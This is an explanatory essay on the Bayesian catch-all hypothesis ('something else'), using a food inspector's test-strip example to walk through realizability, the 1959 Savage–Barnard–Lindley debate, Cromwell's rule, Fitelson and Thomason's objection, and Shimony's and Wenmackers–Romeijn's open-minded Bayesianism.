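# The catch-all hypothesis: reserving probability for explanations nobody has modelled

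## What a catch-all hypothesis is and which two numbers it needs

A catch-all hypothesis is the claim that none of the explanations under consideration is true. Statisticians and philosophers of science also write it as "something else", at the end of a list of definite explanations. It belongs to Bayesian reasoning, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The rule operates on a list of hypotheses and doesn't allow for the whole list being wrong. The catch-all is an attempt to cover that case. Adding it to the list is easy, but using it in a calculation requires two numbers, and it is far from obvious where to get them.

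### The food inspector

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) uses the example of a food safety inspector who visits a restaurant anonymously, orders five dishes and checks each one with a test strip for a harmful strain of Salmonella. She considers two hypotheses, that the kitchen is clean or that it is careless. A clean kitchen takes the precautions against food poisoning that the law requires, and each of its dishes has a 1% chance of being infected. In a careless kitchen the chance is 20%. She assumes that the strips work perfectly, and all five come out positive.

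The probability that she gives a hypothesis before the tests is its prior. Suppose that she leans neither way, so that each kitchen starts at one half. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the evidence actually observed. Both hypotheses treat the dishes as independent, so the chances multiply: 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the clean kitchen and 0.2⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the careless one. The probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is its posterior, and Bayes' theorem supplies it:

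P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the upright bar means "given". Under Bayes' rule, one adopts the left-hand side as one's new degree of belief after learning E. The inspector calculates P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, by multiplying each hypothesis's likelihood by its prior and adding the results, which gives about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of five positives | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
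|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen (1%) | 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Careless kitchen (20%) | 0.5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9999997 |

The careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the clean one. Each positive strip multiplies the odds in favour of carelessness by 20, the ratio of 20% to 1%, so five multiply them by 3.2 million.

An inspector who trusted the last column would close the restaurant. But the data were very improbable even under the winning hypothesis. An inspector testing five dishes per visit would get five positives in a careless kitchen about once in 3,125 visits. That hypothesis won only because five positives are even less likely in a clean kitchen, at once in ten billion visits. Neither hypothesis covers the mundane possibility that the strips may have been contaminated and would turn positive whatever is on the plate.

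### What the fixed list hides

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating as two steps. The reasoner sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then renormalises, scaling up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. Renormalising preserves the ratios between those probabilities but discards their absolute size, so the posteriors alone don't show how well any hypothesis predicted the evidence. If both likelihoods in the table were larger by the same factor, P(E) would grow by that factor too, and the posteriors would not change. Likelihoods of 0.9 and 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, for example, would produce the same last column. One hypothesis would then have made the evidence highly probable, and near-certainty would be easier to defend than in the inspector's case.

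The missing information is in P(E), which the inspector could check before dividing by it. A low value isn't suspicious in itself, because any long and detailed record is improbable. A particular sequence of a hundred tosses of a fair coin has a probability below 10⁻³⁰, and nobody concludes from this that the coin is odd. Five positives are suspicious because she could easily have seen something much more probable. On her two hypotheses, five negatives had a probability of about 0.64, some four thousand times the probability of five positives. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe this contrast as the typical occasion for thinking up a new hypothesis. They also place the decision to do so outside their formal model, so the inspector has to become suspicious without any help from Bayes' rule.

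Suppose she does think of the contaminated strips. That hypothesis had a prior of zero in her original calculation, because she had divided all the probability between the two kitchens. Its likelihood is 1, but multiplying that by a prior of zero gives zero, and five hundred more positive strips would not change the result. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) write in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that, for the standard Bayesian, the probability of a hypothesis that arrives late "is and will always remain 0".

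The usual advice against this trap is to give probability zero only to logical falsehoods and probability one only to logical truths, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. This is sound advice about hypotheses one can name, but the inspector's trouble is with one that had not occurred to her.

### Realizability

She had assumed, without stating it, that one of her two hypotheses was true. In its general form, this assumption is called realizability, and it says that the explicit hypotheses include the true process that generates the observations. An explicit hypothesis is definite enough to give a probability to each possible observation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, states this as a condition on the prior, which must give the true environment a probability above zero. Game theorists say that such a prior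 contains a "grain of truth".

Sterkenburg and de Heide note that a Bayesian's beliefs converge on the truth with probability one if the list of hypotheses is countable and includes the truth. If the truth is missing, the beliefs can stay wrong forever.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines the failure exactly for AI agents. It measures how far a model is from the true process by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an outcome and the model's probability for it. A set of models is misspecified if, for some action open to the agent, even the closest model has a divergence greater than zero. A learner with such a set still settles on whichever models fit the data best.

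Suppose the inspector's strips really are contaminated, so every test comes out positive. Both of her hypotheses are then wrong, but the careless kitchen is closer to the true process, at a distance of ln 5 (about 1.6), than the clean kitchen, at ln 100 (about 4.6). Each dish she tests multiplies the odds in favour of the careless kitchen by 20, making her more certain of a false explanation. After ten positives, the odds are about ten trillion to one.

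Bayesian learning keeps one guarantee without realizability. *Embedded Agency* explains that when forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, a Bayesian mixture never falls behind any hypothesis on its list by more than a fixed amount, which depends only on that hypothesis's prior. The inspector will therefore predict the next strip nearly as well as the careless-kitchen hypothesis does. That is a low bar, since the hypothesis puts the chance of a positive at 20% and every strip is positive. *Embedded Agency* warns that the posterior may still oscillate forever, stated probabilities may not match frequencies, and estimates of averages or hidden causes may be badly off.

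Researchers sometimes assume realizability without believing that it holds. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves results about a program that learns by imitating a demonstrator, and the proofs need a set of models that includes the true demonstrator. The paper concedes that this is infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a demonstrator will never match the real one exactly.

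### Adding "something else"

In a 1959 discussion among statisticians, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces, Leonard Savage said that one can always complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else". Wenmackers and Romeijn formally define this catch-all as all possible ways of assigning probabilities to the evidence, except those that the explicit hypotheses cover. The truth must then lie either among the explicit hypotheses or in the catch-all, so their probabilities can justifiably sum to one.

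Bayes' rule still needs a prior and a likelihood for every entry. Write τ (the Greek letter tau) for the prior share of the catch-all, meaning the probability that it receives before the evidence. Write x for its likelihood, the probability of the evidence under "something else". The explicit hypotheses divide the remaining 1 − τ among themselves in their old proportions, and the overall probability of the evidence becomes

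P(E) = (1 − τ) × [sum over explicit hypotheses of P(H | list) × P(E | H)] + τ × x

where P(H | list) is the prior that a hypothesis had when the list was all there was. For the inspector, the sum in brackets is the old 1.6 × 10⁻⁴:

P(E) = (1 − τ) × 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ + τ × x

The posterior share of the catch-all is its own term divided by the whole, τx / P(E). The dependence is easier to see in odds:

posterior share / (1 − posterior share) = [τ / (1 − τ)] × [x / (1.6 × 10⁻⁴)]

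The first factor on the right is where the share starts, and the second determines whether it rises or falls. If the probability of five positives under "something else" is above 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, the share rises. If it is lower, the share falls, even though both explicit hypotheses predicted the positives badly. Both numbers are needed, because for a fixed τ the posterior share can still drop to zero or climb well above τ, depending on x, and for a fixed x a small enough τ can make the posterior share arbitrarily low.

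The same P(E) is the denominator in the posterior of every explicit hypothesis, so the inspector can no longer calculate the probability of the careless kitchen, which she had put at 0.9999997. She can still compare the two kitchens, because 1 − τ and P(E) cancel from the ratio. The careless kitchen remains 3.2 million times as probable as the clean one.

It is hard to justify particular values for τ and x. For τ, Wenmackers and Romeijn argue that a scientist ordinarily sets the prior of a hypothesis by comparing the theory behind it with rival theories, and "none of the above" has no theory behind it.

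The value of x is harder to set, because it is an average over every hypothesis in the catch-all. Five positives would have a probability of 1 if the strips were contaminated and 0 if they had expired and never reacted. A bad batch of eggs used in all five dishes would give a value in between and would also break the assumption that the dishes are independent. To average these values, the inspector needs weights, which would be priors for hypotheses she has not listed and mostly has not imagined. She also needs a probability under "something else" for each of the 32 possible sequences of results from five strips. These must sum to one, so a higher probability for five positives leaves less for the other sequences.

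Savage partly agreed, conceding that the probability of a datum given "something else" would be particularly vague. He also conceded that the probability of "something else" itself might be poorly defined, though he thought it was usually very small. The statistician George Barnard was not satisfied. He asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know.

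Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) faced the same two gaps in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, which estimates how probable it is that various AI systems and animals are conscious. They take 13 perspectives on consciousness, work out what the evidence implies on each, and average the results according to how plausible experts find each perspective. As they acknowledge, the averaging treats the 13 perspectives as exhaustive, which they are not. They considered reserving some probability for an "Unknown Theory X" but decided against it, because they knew neither what prior to give it nor what it would predict about the systems. To fill the second gap, they suggest generating an Unknown Theory X at random for each run of the model. This would supply a prediction, but it is hard to see why a random draw from the features already in the model should resemble the theory that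 everyone has missed.

### Where the views divide

An agent that can see the probability of "something else" rising might stop and ask a person before acting on models that no longer fit. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted reward falls below a threshold, but the paper's guarantees assume that the true environment is among the agent's models. A rising catch-all probability might provide the warning that such an agent would need when that assumption fails.

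There are four views of the catch-all. Savage held that "something else" can have a small ordinary probability, much like any other hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn keep it on the list of hypotheses but don't give its probability a number. Others try to estimate that probability from a model of novelty, which uses how often new kinds of thing have turned up so far to predict how often they will turn up next. The fourth view is that the catch-all is unnecessary. These views differ on whether anyone can estimate the catch-all's probability, whether that probability rises when every explicit hypothesis is wrong, and whether an artificial agent can use the rise to decide when to ask for help.

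## First view: give "something else" a small ordinary probability

Savage proposed "something else" in reply to an objection from Barnard during a 1959 discussion in London, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, 1962). Savage had remarked that the probabilities of a set of hypotheses add up to one, whereas their likelihoods have no fixed total. Barnard, who preferred to work with likelihoods, answered that the probabilities add up to one only if the set covers every possibility. He thought nobody could ever list every hypothesis that might explain some data, because someone with more imagination or information might later think of another. A list has to leave room for such hypotheses, and Barnard thought its probabilities could then no longer be said to add up to one.

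### The London discussion

Savage agreed that real lists are incomplete and proposed adding "something else" to them. He thought this was quite workable for anyone who could believe in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable.

His example was the melting point of californium, an artificial radioactive metal. To ask for its melting point is, in effect, to offer a list of temperatures as if it were exhaustive. But californium might turn straight into vapour, or it might behave like glass and have no definite melting point. Savage pointed out that Bayes' theorem still gives a posterior for the melting point on the condition that there is one:

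P(m | E, it melts) ∝ P(m | it melts) × P(E | m)

Here m is a possible melting point, E is the thermometer reading, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The calculation doesn't use the probability that californium has no melting point, or the probability of the reading if it has none.

Barnard replied with his question about the probability of a penny coming up heads given "something else". He said that a hypothesis must be defined well enough to give probabilities to the data before one can calculate with it, and that conditional posteriors like the one for californium were not enough for practical purposes.

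Lindley called this a red herring. He said a posterior only describes how probability divides among the hypotheses people have suggested, assuming there is nothing new. If somebody proposes a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, one adds it. Maurice Bartlett objected that this was inconsistent, since the new hypothesis would have a prior of zero one day and a positive one the next. Lindley replied that its prior had never been zero. He might give all the unsuggested hypotheses together a probability of ε (epsilon, the usual letter for a small quantity), and his posterior described the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard observed that ε could be anything up to one, and added, "Choice of letter has an emotional significance." Lindley said he did not care how large it was, so long as it was not one.

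By this point Lindley was defending a different position from Savage's. Savage needed "something else" to be improbable, so that the probabilities of the other hypotheses would be nearly right without adjustment. Lindley's statements are correct for any ε below one, because they concern only the other hypotheses. This makes them safer but less informative, which was the weakness Barnard attacked.

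He imagined considering one set of hypotheses about a penny and giving a probability of one third to its being unbiased, then testing another penny against a different set and again arriving at one third. He saw no reason why the two results should lead to the same action. For example, if "something else" has a posterior probability of 1% in the first case and 60% in the second, the overall probability that the penny is unbiased is 0.33 for the first penny but 0.13 for the second.

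Lindley answered that all probabilities are conditional, that a probability of a third still means a third, and that he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard said Lindley could do so only if he knew the condition to be true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet. Barnard agreed that one could make such a bet but said it was not what they were aiming at. Egon Pearson thought that people start out knowing their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer.

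Barnard's last argument was that likelihoods already show how strongly the data favour one listed hypothesis over another. Probabilities are supposed to add the odds on a hypothesis against "the rest of the universe", but a probability conditional on the list doesn't give those odds. This seems right, and it matters for anyone who has to act. The food inspector's 0.9999997 for the careless kitchen is correct if one of her two hypotheses is true, but the restaurant will close even if both are false.

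### Betting on "something else"

In the end, Savage sided with Lindley. He added that he could assign probabilities given "something else", and that they would have the same operational meaning as any others, though they would rest more on intuition than on reasoning.

Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, defines a person's probability for an event by comparing two gambles. One offers a prize for drawing a white ball from an urn with *a* white balls and *b* black ones. The other offers the same prize if the event turns out to be true. A person who is indifferent between the two gives the event a probability of a / (a + b). So someone who is indifferent between winning the prize if every listed hypothesis is false and winning it for drawing the only white ball among a hundred gives "something else" a probability of 1%. This comparison doesn't require a theory of what else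 might be true. It also doesn't matter much that the probability is hard to find. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, remarks that people believe there is a distance to the moon without knowing how to measure it.

Bets can also give a meaning to Barnard's question about the penny. A conditional probability corresponds to a bet that is called off if the condition fails. A bet on heads given "something else" would go ahead only if all the explicit hypotheses were false.

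Such bets can be hard to settle, and Lindley held that a gamble has meaning only if someone can eventually settle it. A bet about californium is easy to settle, since a chemist can heat a sample and see whether it melts. A bet on a list of fundamental theories is much harder, because experiments may refute all of them but will never establish that one is exactly true. Lindley allowed talk of things nobody can observe, such as a model's parameters, because they influence things that people can observe and bet on. But a hypothesis influences observations in this sense only through the probabilities it gives them, and Barnard said nobody has those probabilities for "something else". The betting interpretation therefore works best where the neglected possibilities are fairly easy to recognise once they occur.

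### Cromwell's rule

The best argument for the first view supports reserving some probability, whatever the amount. In 1980 Lindley called priors of zero unreasonably rigid and proposed Cromwell's rule, an extra requirement that Bayesian reasoners avoid them, at least for quantities that can take only a finite number of values. He named it after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650 asking it to think it possible that it might be mistaken. Lindley wrote elsewhere that one should leave a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese. One in a million would do, but with a probability of zero, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change one's mind.

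Lindley's 1980 paper illustrates the rule with a scientist watching a sequence of zeros and ones. If she is certain it behaves like tosses of a fair coin, then even after a hundred zeros she gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. She does better by treating the chance of a one as unknown, since her forecast then follows the proportion of ones so far. But if the digits alternate, that proportion is a half, and she again forecasts an even chance even though the next digit is obvious. A model in which each digit depends on the one before it can handle alternation but fails on 011011011. Letting each digit depend on the previous two handles that pattern, and more complex patterns require further models of the same kind. Each model fails because it gives no probability to the patterns that the next one allows. Lindley thought it realistic to work with a simple model whose probability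 is near one and be prepared to abandon it when unexpected data appear.

Wenmackers and Romeijn see the catch-all as a way of keeping Cromwell's rule, although they follow the philosopher Abner Shimony in not giving it a numerical probability. Hypotheses that nobody has thought of are then listed as a group, although none can be listed by name. This protects the inspector from being permanently unable to believe in contaminated strips, but it doesn't help her think of that explanation. In Lindley's example, too, somebody has to notice that the digits alternate and work out a model that allows for it.

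Lindley accepted this and made it a principle. The 1980 paper compares two sequences that are equally improbable if the digits are tosses of a fair coin. One has ones in the odd places and zeros in the even places, and the other has ones in the prime-numbered places and zeros elsewhere. For the first sequence, the scientist can see a reasonably plausible alternative that would explain the data. Lindley thought she has no such alternative for the second and can only conclude that she has seen something unusual. *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures* (Lindley, 1990) states more generally that a hypothesis remains plausible, however improbable the data are under it, unless a wider set of hypotheses contains one that makes them more probable. Lindley later compared this to voting, where one should choose the best candidate available, "even if awful".

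On this account, ε is probability held in reserve, to be assigned to new hypotheses as priors once somebody has formulated them. Data cannot raise ε directly, because nobody has said what "something else" predicts. The prime number example makes this hard to accept. Anyone who saw a sequence with ones in exactly the prime positions among its first thousand places would suspect that somebody had arranged it, long before having a definite model of who did it or how. That suspicion is a belief in "something else", and the data have strengthened it.

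### Bringing in the new hypothesis

Lindley did not explain in 1959 how to bring in a brilliant new hypothesis. If ε has been reserved, the obvious method is to give the new hypothesis part of it. This also answers Bartlett, because the new hypothesis then gets its prior from ε. The philosopher John Earman later called this shaving the new theory off from the catch-all.

In *The Problem of New Theories*, Aronowitz illustrates what the reserve achieves by imagining that she finds pears in the fridge and wonders whether her roommate has been shopping. The pears have leaves and no stickers, and it occurs to her that her friend Nina, who grows pears, may have visited. If her list had only "roommate shopped" and "no one shopped", she could never arrive at Nina's visit by ruling out possibilities on it. If the list also had "something else", she would only need to divide that entry to include the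 visit. Aronowitz still finds the catch-all unsatisfactory as a general solution, partly because it is hard to say what probability it should have and partly because people often don't seem to reason with one.

Maher (1995) was more confident, concluding in *Probabilities for new theories* that Bayesian theory deals successfully with theories nobody had entertained before. He held that it can show what sorts of method to use in giving them probabilities, and that it allows the probabilities of existing theories to change as a result.

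The change in the existing probabilities can be larger than one might expect. Suppose that the inspector had reserved one part in a thousand for "something else", and that when she thinks of contaminated strips she gives them all of it. Suppose also that contamination is equally likely whichever kitchen she is in. If she redoes the calculation from the start, the contaminated strips begin at 0.001 and make five positives certain, while her two old hypotheses together begin at 0.999 and give five positives a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The posterior probability of contamination is

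0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 1.6 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.86

If the strips are contaminated, she learns nothing about the kitchen from the results. The 0.86 probability of contamination therefore splits evenly between clean and careless, and the probability that the kitchen is careless is 0.14 + 0.43 = 0.57, down from her earlier 0.9999997. The odds that it is careless are now about four to three, although if the strips work, it is still 3.2 million times as likely to be careless as clean, as Lindley would insist.

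Lindley argued that a statistician whose model fails need not start afresh, because the old model is usually a special case of a larger one. For example, if the inspector adds a false-positive rate for the strips to her model, her old model is the case where that rate is zero. She can keep all her earlier conclusions, provided she treats them as conditional on a rate of zero. But she could not have learned from ε that she needed to add a false-positive rate.

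### How small is small enough?

Most people would call one part in a thousand "rather improbable", and a share that small looks safe to ignore, yet it was enough to overturn a near-certainty.

Lindley gives the best reason. Let M be the claim that the truth is on the explicit list, and ε the probability that it isn't. For any event X,

P(X) − P(X | M) = ε × [P(X | not M) − P(X | M)]

The bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so its size cannot exceed one. Ignoring "something else" therefore makes the probability of X wrong by at most ε. (Lindley uses a looser limit of 2ε.) That limit is reassuring for prediction, but less so once the data are in. Lindley warned that the data may give reason to think M is false, and that assuming M will then seriously affect the calculations. The inspector's two hypotheses gave five positives a probability of 0.00016. Adding the reserve for contaminated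 strips raises this to 0.00116. The difference is 0.001, consistent with the formula, but the second figure is about seven times the first, and she has to divide by it to get her posteriors.

Fitelson and Thomason (2008) turned this weakness into a general objection in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*. They object to an assumption they find, often unstated, in Bayesian accounts of the history of science. The assumption is that if the priors of the known theories add up to nearly one, a calculation using only those theories will give any theory's posterior very accurately.

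They begin with a theorem that seems to support the assumption. They rank the rivals of a theory T by their priors and drop the lowest-ranked ones, which together must hold less than a fraction δ (delta) of the probability that T is false. No theory can give the evidence a probability above one, so the dropped theories contribute at most their combined prior, which is less than δ × P(not T), to the probability that T is false and the evidence occurs. Dividing by P(not T) shows that the probability of the evidence given that T is false is off by less than δ. But, as in Lindley's formula, the guarantee covers only the absolute size of the error. If the evidence has a probability far below δ, an error smaller than δ can still be much larger than that probability.

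Their main example is an urn with 10¹⁵ balls. Somebody tossed a fair coin until it came up heads, then filled the urn according to the number of tosses. If heads came on the first toss, theory A is true and the urn has one ball marked Z and the rest marked A. If it came on the second, theory B is true and the urn has one ball marked Z and the rest marked B, and so on up to theory Y. If it came on the 26th, theory Z is true and every ball is marked Z. (If 26 tosses produce no heads, the tossing starts again, which hardly affects the probabilities.) You draw one ball, and it is marked Z.

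Fitelson and Thomason ask what happens if you leave out theories X, Y and Z because they are so improbable. Their combined prior probability is about one in ten million, well within a tolerance of one in a million.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of drawing a Z ball | Posterior, all theories included | Posterior, X, Y and Z left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 |
| B to W together | 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 |
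| X and Y together | 8.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | – |
| Z | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 0.99999993 | – |

With the three theories left out, drawing the Z ball leaves theory A's probability at 0.5. With all the theories included, its posterior is 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ divided by 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so the shortcut makes theory A about 15 million times too probable. (Fitelson and Thomason print 3 × 10⁻⁷, but their own fraction works out to 3 × 10⁻⁸.)

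They also give an example about the shape of the Earth. Suppose we are 99.9999% sure that the Earth is roughly a sphere resting on nothing, and then every astronaut and every photograph from space indicates that it is a tetrahedron. They give the tetrahedron, which nobody had thought worth mentioning, a prior of one in ten million. The sphere's probability stays at about 0.99999 if we leave the tetrahedron out, but falls to about 0.001 if we include it.

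Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one can ignore unknown theories only if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. It is certain that no unknown theory makes the evidence very probable.
2. At least one of the known theories in the calculation makes the evidence reasonably probable.

The conditions are informal, and a known theory with a negligible prior would hardly satisfy the second as intended. The formula for the posterior share makes the comparison exact. "Something else" contributes its prior share τ times its likelihood x, and one can ignore it if this product is much smaller than what the explicit hypotheses contribute. When a well-supported theory led everyone to expect the evidence, the explicit hypotheses contribute a lot, so a small τ makes little difference.

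Evidence is surprising when all the known theories made it improbable, so surprising evidence fails the second condition. The first condition requires certainty about the predictions of theories that nobody has formulated. A chemist might come close to that certainty on a narrow question with few possible answers, but for a general theory it is hard to see where it could come from. Fitelson and Thomason suspect that neither condition held in many episodes in the history of science.

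A defender of the first view could reply that theory Z was never unknown. It had a definite prior and a definite prediction, and anyone who draws a Z ball will put the theory straight back on the list. Fitelson and Thomason grant something like this for working scientists. They say many scientists see in such situations that they must take the implausible theory very seriously. Lindley could add that his conditional statement is still correct, since theory A does have a probability of 0.5 given that the truth lies between A and W. But hardly anyone holding a Z ball would want to know that. And if theory Z really had been unknown, there would have been no theory to put back, only a share of probability labelled "something else", with no prediction.

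Savage's condition was that one can believe in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable. To be sure after five positives that its posterior share is below 1%, whatever it predicts, the inspector would need to give it a prior share below about one in 600,000. After ten positives, the prior share would have to be below about one in two billion. She cannot know beforehand which of these limits she will need, and probably no one can, in good faith, distinguish between such small probabilities in their own beliefs.

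## Second view: keep the catch-all but leave its share without a number

If nobody can tell whether the catch-all's prior share should be one in 600,000 or one in two billion, perhaps the inspector should leave it without a number. She could keep "something else" on her list to acknowledge that the list may be wrong, and give numbers only to the hypotheses she can state. Abner Shimony proposed this in a 1970 essay on scientific inference, and Wenmackers and Romeijn later built a formal system on it. The reasoner no longer has to invent a figure, but she gives up every absolute probability and may also lose the guarantee that her predictions will approach the truth.

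### Tempered personalism

Shimony started from personalism, which treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief and asks only that they obey the laws of probability. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, calls the pure form of this view frightening, since it lets a scientist give a hypothesis a tiny prior because of a hangover or a dislike of its author's politics. To prevent this, Shimony added a constraint, the tempering condition. In *Vindication*, a later reply to a critic, he asks that a seriously proposed hypothesis have a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of the investigation. He credits the idea to Harold Jeffreys, who published it in 1939.

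How high the prior must be depends on the evidence to come. Each positive strip multiplies the odds of contaminated strips against a careless kitchen by five, so ten positives multiply them by nearly ten million. That would put a contamination hypothesis well ahead if it started at one in a million, but leave it far behind if it started at one in a billion. If the inspector plans to test ten dishes, and somebody has seriously suggested that the strips are bad, the second prior breaks the tempering condition because it decides the question before she tests any of them.

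According to Salmon, Shimony argued from the history of science. Scientists have made progress over four or five centuries, so the hypotheses they seriously put forward must have some chance of success. But science is also difficult and scientists are fallible, which counts against priors near one. Salmon takes Shimony to conclude that the explicit hypotheses should have fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one.

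This is hard to reconcile with Wenmackers and Romeijn's report that Shimony wanted no numerical weight for the catch-all. Both accounts can be right if nobody is supposed to turn "fairly high" into a number. But if the share is above a half, whatever its exact value, every explicit hypothesis starts out more likely false than true. Accepting one at the end of an investigation then can't mean finding it highly probable, unless somebody has worked out how the catch-all's share changed along the way. Sterkenburg and de Heide read Shimony as making inference relative to the hypotheses that people have seriously proposed so far, a set that grows over time. On that reading, accepting a hypothesis seems to mean preferring it to its known rivals.

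### Salmon's ratio

Salmon thought that preferring one theory to another was all that scientists needed. He considered the likelihood of the catch-all "totally intractable", because to estimate it one would have to guess the future history of science. His way out was to divide Bayes' theorem for one theory by Bayes' theorem for another:

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)]

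The catch-all drops out, as it did with the two kitchens. Someone who prefers T₁ should switch to T₂ when the evidence favours T₂ by a larger factor than the priors favoured T₁. An inspector who first thought a clean kitchen 1,000 times as probable as a careless one would switch at the third positive strip, because two strips multiply the odds by 400 and three by 8,000.

The ratio leaves out the possibility that both theories are wrong, as one of Salmon's own historical cases shows. In 1831 the Scottish physicist David Brewster reported to the British Association on the state of optics. Most physicists were coming to think of light as a wave in an invisible ether, but Brewster still favoured Newton's theory that it consists of particles. He had found that sunlight passing through certain gases loses very narrow bands of its spectrum. He couldn't see why the ether inside a gas should let through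 two waves of nearly the same length and stop one between them. He had no explanation in terms of particles either. The dark lines turned out to depend on the structure of atoms, and they played a part in the overthrow of classical physics.

Salmon remarks, with hindsight, that the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point". Nobody could have learned this from his ratio in 1831, because the ratio between two theories doesn't change if both make the dark lines extremely improbable, and to the same degree. A follower of Salmon would have gone on preferring the wave theory to the particle theory, and rightly, while the evidence was turning against both.

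### Who counts as serious?

The philosopher Paul Teller accepted the tempering condition but raised two objections to Shimony's treatment of it, which Shimony restates in his reply. The first was that Shimony had not fully explained "seriously proposed", so nobody could tell how much the condition excluded. The second was that Shimony had tried to justify the condition before appealing to any facts about the world. Teller thought this impossible because, however one defines "seriously proposed", it is a question of fact whether serious proposals are more likely than all the others to come close to the truth.

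Shimony foresaw that a precise definition of a serious proposal would be arbitrary, but that without one too much would depend on personal judgement. He answered that centuries of inquiry have taught people something about where good hypotheses come from, such as immersion in a subject and the use of analogies. He thought most researchers already use a vague standard of this kind, counting a proposal as serious if it arises in circumstances that have favoured good guesses before. He preferred to admit any hypothesis that meets the standards of successful scientific institutions, whoever proposes it, rather than only those from people with the right credentials, and he expected those standards to change as people learned more. He did not think the remaining vagueness mattered much.

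Shimony gave more ground on the question of fact. He agreed that he had probably been wrong to separate the two kinds of justification so sharply, and he rebuilt his argument to include experience. If we refuse to favour serious proposals over frivolous ones or those nobody has made, he argued, we in effect doubt that people can guess well at all. Anyone who wants systematic knowledge gains nothing from this doubt and may lose everything. Shimony called such an argument a vindication, meaning that it recommends a policy because there is nothing to lose by it, without showing that the policy will succeed. Teller wanted to rely on the history of science alone. Shimony replied that the truths scientists look for are mostly universal laws, which go beyond any finite body of data, so a claim about which sorts of hypothesis lie near them would need enormous extrapolation. Teller would then need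 a vindication to defend the extrapolation.

The argument is a reasonable defence of favouring a serious hypothesis over any particular frivolous one, but it does not limit the total probability of the hypotheses nobody has proposed. There are so many of these that together they could easily be more probable than all the listed hypotheses combined, even if no single one deserves attention.

Shimony discusses a similar problem in disagreements over likelihoods. One investigator may suspect that a sample is biased when another doesn't, because they know different things. They can often settle the matter with a separate check. But if they let "possible but unspecified biases" undermine their trust in every check, he says, they have let scepticism block the road to inquiry. Once somebody mentions the strips, the inspector could follow this advice by dipping one in sterile water. A positive result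 would show that the strip was bad. After a negative result, she would go back to the kitchen without worrying about whatever else might be wrong. That is sensible, but she still wouldn't know how large a risk she was ignoring.

### Speaking of the share, or keeping silent

Wenmackers and Romeijn offer two ways to calculate with a catch-all that has no number. They call the first vocal open-minded Bayesianism. The inspector writes down the prior share τ and the likelihood x and carries both through every calculation as symbols. The posterior of an explicit hypothesis H is then

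P(H | E) = (1 − τ) × P(H | list) × P(E | H) / P(E)

where P(E) contains the unknown term τ × x. She knows only that τ lies strictly between zero and one, so she can't work out the left-hand side. The following table fills in some values for the symbols, to show how much depends on them after five positive strips.

| τ | x | "Something else" | Careless kitchen | Careless against clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
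| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0006 | 0.9994 | 3.2 million to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.984 | 0.016 | 3.2 million to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 3.2 million to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | 3.2 million to 1 |

Only the last column stays the same. The inspector doesn't know whether the strips count for or against carelessness. In the first two rows, the probability that the kitchen is careless starts at 0.495, and five positives raise it to near-certainty in one row and lower it to 0.016 in the other. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that the change from prior to posterior is harder to determine than the posterior, since the two contain different unknown factors.

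In the second version, silent open-minded Bayesianism, she leaves the symbols out and makes every statement conditional on the list:

P(H | E, list) = P(H | list) × P(E | H) / P(E | list)

All the terms on the right have values, and the result for the careless kitchen is still 0.9999997. That figure is now conditional on one of her two hypotheses being true, and she gives no unconditional probability. This is close to what Lindley defended in 1959, and it is open to Barnard's complaint. Wenmackers and Romeijn raise the complaint themselves, writing that the agent can't keep hiding behind the conditional bar, and they accept it. Their system determines what she should believe only while she supposes, without committing herself, that the truth is on her list.

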